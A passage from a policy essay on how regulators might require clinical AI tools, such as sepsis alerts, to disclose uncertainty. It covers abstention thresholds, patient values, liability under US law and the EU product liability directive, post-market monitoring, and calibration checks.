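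This version would be dangerous for sepsis. With α at 0.2, the tool would answer "no sepsis" for the patient with a 14% risk, because that answer has only a 14% chance of being wrong. The formula gives a missed case and a false alert equal weight. But the tool's 10% alert threshold implies that a missed case is nine times as bad, because at that risk staff receive nine false alerts for every true one. If a false alert counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed case as 9, staying silent about this patient has an expected harm of 0.14 × 9 = 1.26, and alerting has an expected harm of 0.86. The tool should therefore alert unless the harm from abstaining is below 0.86.

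A duty to abstain "when uncertain" would let the manufacturer decide how uncertain the software must be before it abstains. A company worried about lawsuits could set that threshold so low that its tool seldom gave an answer. The rule would need to limit how often the software abstains.

The missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment also count against abstention. As a possible remedy, Kompa and colleagues suggest keeping the output visible and adding a message that a person needs to look at the case. Jabbour's team tested hidden scores, so their result does not show whether this would work. It would also lose some of abstention's main benefit, because clinicians could still follow a wrong score.

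A regulator could instead restrict the software to certain groups of patients. Paragon Health Institute cites the ethicists Robert Vandersluis and Julian Savulescu, who would withhold an algorithm from groups in which it is likely to perform poorly. In one of their examples, doctors would not use a breast cancer algorithm for men because it was trained only on women. The institute objects that software may still work for a particular patient from an underrepresented group. That is a fair objection to excluding everyone in such a group, but it is weaker where the developer has no data on the group.

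### Whose values should decide uncertain cases?

The costs in the sepsis example are value judgements. Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski argue that a software developer should not make those judgements for every patient. In their main example, breast screening, one woman may prefer an unnecessary biopsy to any chance of a missed cancer, while another may be more afraid of needless treatment. Software that recommends a biopsy above a fixed probability ignores this difference and hides the uncertainty.

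They suggest that the software could instead show the probability and leave the threshold to the clinician and the patient, or adjust the threshold based on the patient's answers to a questionnaire, much as financial advisers ask investors how much risk they will accept. When they surveyed US patient-advocacy groups, most respondents were concerned that a person or an algorithm might hide uncertainty about their scan.

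Birch and his co-authors acknowledge that the wording of a questionnaire can influence the answers and that many patients do not know what overdiagnosis is. Some patients also have no preference, so the software still needs a default threshold. The co-authors also warn against false precision and think a range may be better than a single probability if the training data were few or unrepresentative.

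Their argument suits decisions that allow time for a conversation, such as whether to have a biopsy or take a statin. A patient with suspected sepsis may be too ill to discuss thresholds, and the hospital must also consider how many alerts its staff can handle. The manufacturer could still disclose the threshold and the trade-off behind it. *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* describes a related proposal for a label recording how a tool behaves in test cases where the right choice depends on values. A hospital could then see, for example, that a tool's choices are closer to most insurers' choices than to most patients'.

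### Which software the duty should cover

A single display rule would suit some products badly, so the requirement should depend on how much harm a wrong output could cause, how long the clinician has to think, and whether the output hides borderline cases.

| Software | Why it differs | Disclosure that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator of ten-year cardiovascular risk | There is time to discuss the result | Interval on screen when it crosses the treatment threshold |
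| Sepsis alert | Staff may have only minutes | A short input warning with a next step, and error rates in the labelling |
| Image reader that marks nodules | A mark looks the same for clear and borderline findings | A graded score with a stated meaning, and a warning for unusual images |
| Language-model assistant | One answer may contain several claims | Error rates for each task, including among answers it presents as confident |
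| Reminder that follows a fixed dosing rule | Users can check the rule | The rule, its source and any missing input |

When a decision is urgent, the screen should therefore show less, but the tool needs more testing before sale because a nurse has no time to find its mistakes. Higher risk justifies more testing and more frequent checks, but does not by itself justify putting more numbers on the screen.

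A tool's legal status is a poor guide to what regulators should require of it or how they should enforce it. Pew notes that some AI tools fall outside FDA's authority, and after 27 December 2026 no federal model-card requirement will cover them either. FDA cannot impose device rules on software that Congress has excluded from the device definition. Congress could create a separate disclosure duty, or ONC could restore the model-card requirement through its certification of health records.

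If a disclosure duty applied only to devices and were costly, a company might redesign its product to fall outside the definition of a device, for instance by offering several options instead of one recommendation. A duty based on what the software does would remove that incentive and could also cover tools that hospitals build for themselves. It would need to exempt simple reminders, or small developers would have to complete paperwork that doesn't protect anyone.

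### A fixed display, or proof that the display works

A regulator could prescribe the display, for example a risk followed by its 95% interval. A fixed format is easy to comply with and inspect, and a nurse who moves between hospitals would find the same layout. But the regulator might choose a poor format, since people have misread intervals in experiments. The law could also keep requiring a format after the evidence no longer supports it.

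The alternative is to let manufacturers choose a display and make them prove that it improves decisions. This targets the real goal, but a trial is expensive because it needs thousands of cases when the software is rarely wrong. Few small companies could afford one for each product. Manufacturers could also make their displays look more effective than they are by testing them with an unrealistic share of wrong advice.

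An intermediate rule would define each figure and how to test it, but let manufacturers choose the layout. Every product would use the same definition of "risk", and its manufacturer would have to show in a small usability study that intended users understand the screen. For common products such as sepsis alerts, public funders could pay for one large trial of a display. If the display succeeded, the regulator could make it the default, and a company that wanted a different one would have to test it.

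Checking the figures costs money too. The calibration test described earlier needs about 9,500 inpatients. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each record, that would take nearly 1,600 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. A local check of 100 patients would take about 17 hours. It therefore makes sense for the manufacturer to run the large test and for each hospital to run a small one. Automated review of records could shorten both checks, though it could misclassify some patients.

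### Does disclosure shift blame to clinicians?

In the US, disclosure can shift some blame to clinicians. Under the state laws that govern most medical injury claims, a patient who sues a doctor must usually show that the care fell below the standard expected of a reasonable colleague. A record that the doctor ignored a "low confidence" warning would help the patient's case, though a record that the doctor saw the warning and ordered a blood test would help the defence.

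Disclosure can also protect the manufacturer. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most states apply to prescription drugs and many to medical devices, a manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor instead of the patient. A clear warning gives less protection against a claim that the design was defective. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and there is little case law on clinical AI, so how they would treat a displayed uncertainty interval is uncertain.

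Clinicians therefore have some reason to worry about vague warnings. If most outputs carry a "low confidence" message, it gives a doctor nothing to act on, but a lawyer can quote it later. A warning that identifies a missing test at least gives the doctor a reasonable way to respond.

The EU's new product liability rules make it harder for a manufacturer to shift blame in this way. They apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, as the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) clarifies. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Several of its provisions bear on disclosure:

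- Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, according to recital 31, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every possible error.
- For a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to do so (Article 7). The directive's example is a smoke alarm, and a patient could argue that a sepsis alert is similar.
- Courts presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred, although the manufacturer can rebut this (Article 10).
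- The manufacturer's liability to the patient does not fall because a third party, such as a doctor, also contributed to the harm (Article 13).

If a defective sepsis tool missed a case and the doctor had ignored its warning, the patient could still recover full compensation from the manufacturer. The doctor might also be liable, because the directive leaves national negligence rules in place. National law may also let the manufacturer recover part of the compensation from the hospital.

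Article 10 could also help enforce a disclosure rule. If EU law made a missing-input warning a mandatory safety requirement, a patient harmed by a tool without one would start with a presumption that the tool was defective. But Article 11 exempts a manufacturer whose product is defective because it complied with the law. A regulator that prescribed a misleading display in detail could give manufacturers a defence, which is another reason to leave them some choice of layout.

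EU countries must pass national laws to put the directive into effect, and many were running late. With fewer than four months to the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that Germany's new act covers AI decision support and abolishes the cap on liability. Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products* says the directive's coverage of software is more important now that the EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

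### Who checks the figures

FDA would struggle to check every product itself. Coleman and Pencina report that the agency has suggested it lacks the staff to monitor all AI devices. It can order a manufacturer to study a device after sale under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, but fewer than ten such studies began each year in the past decade. Coleman and Pencina want developers and hospitals to share the monitoring through networks that collect outcomes in a standard form. They think that hospitals will volunteer only if FDA identifies the riskiest systems and the data are easy to collect, and that someone has to pay for the work.

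Hospitals have the outcome data and manufacturers know the software, but both have a reason to avoid bad news, since a manufacturer could lose sales and a hospital could expose its own mistakes. A workable arrangement would be for hospitals to report scores and outcomes, manufacturers to analyse them, and the regulator or an independent auditor to repeat the analysis for a sample of products. The regulator would also need the power to make a manufacturer correct a false figure or remove it from the screen.

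Uncertainty estimates should be rechecked after any change to the model, the patients or the equipment. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* warns that these estimates can become unreliable when the data change, which is when clinicians most need them.

Banerji and colleagues recount that Covid-19 altered the relationships between clinical measurements, and sepsis systems raised so many false alarms that some hospitals switched them off. A yearly check could have come months too late. A sudden rise in alerts should therefore trigger an immediate recheck of the software, even before anyone knows the patients' outcomes.

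### Signs that the rule is failing

A manufacturer can protect itself by attaching "low confidence" to almost everything. The invented tool makes 105 errors per 1,000 patients: 10 missed cases and 95 false alerts. If it put the warning on 900 patients chosen at random, about 95 of the 105 errors would carry it. The manufacturer could truthfully say it warned about 90% of its errors, but the error rate would be about 10.5% both among patients with the warning and among those without it. Regulators should compare the error rates of these two groups, and also look for uncertainty intervals so wide that they almost always contain the true value.

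A warning meant for urgent decisions has also failed if clinicians rarely open it, which software can track by logging how often they follow a link or expand a panel. The same log would be a poor test of a technical report for a hospital committee, which may need to open it only once. A high count does not prove success either, because staff may click on a warning just to dismiss it.

Stated risks can also drift from observed frequencies. Suppose a hospital reviews 200 patients with a predicted risk of about 20%. If the tool is well calibrated, about 40 should have sepsis, and the count will usually fall between 29 and 51. A count of 60 would suggest that the tool now underestimates the risk. But even a well-calibrated tool will produce a count outside that range about once in 20 checks, or once every five years if the hospital checks quarterly, so a single bad result should lead to a larger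 test before any penalty.
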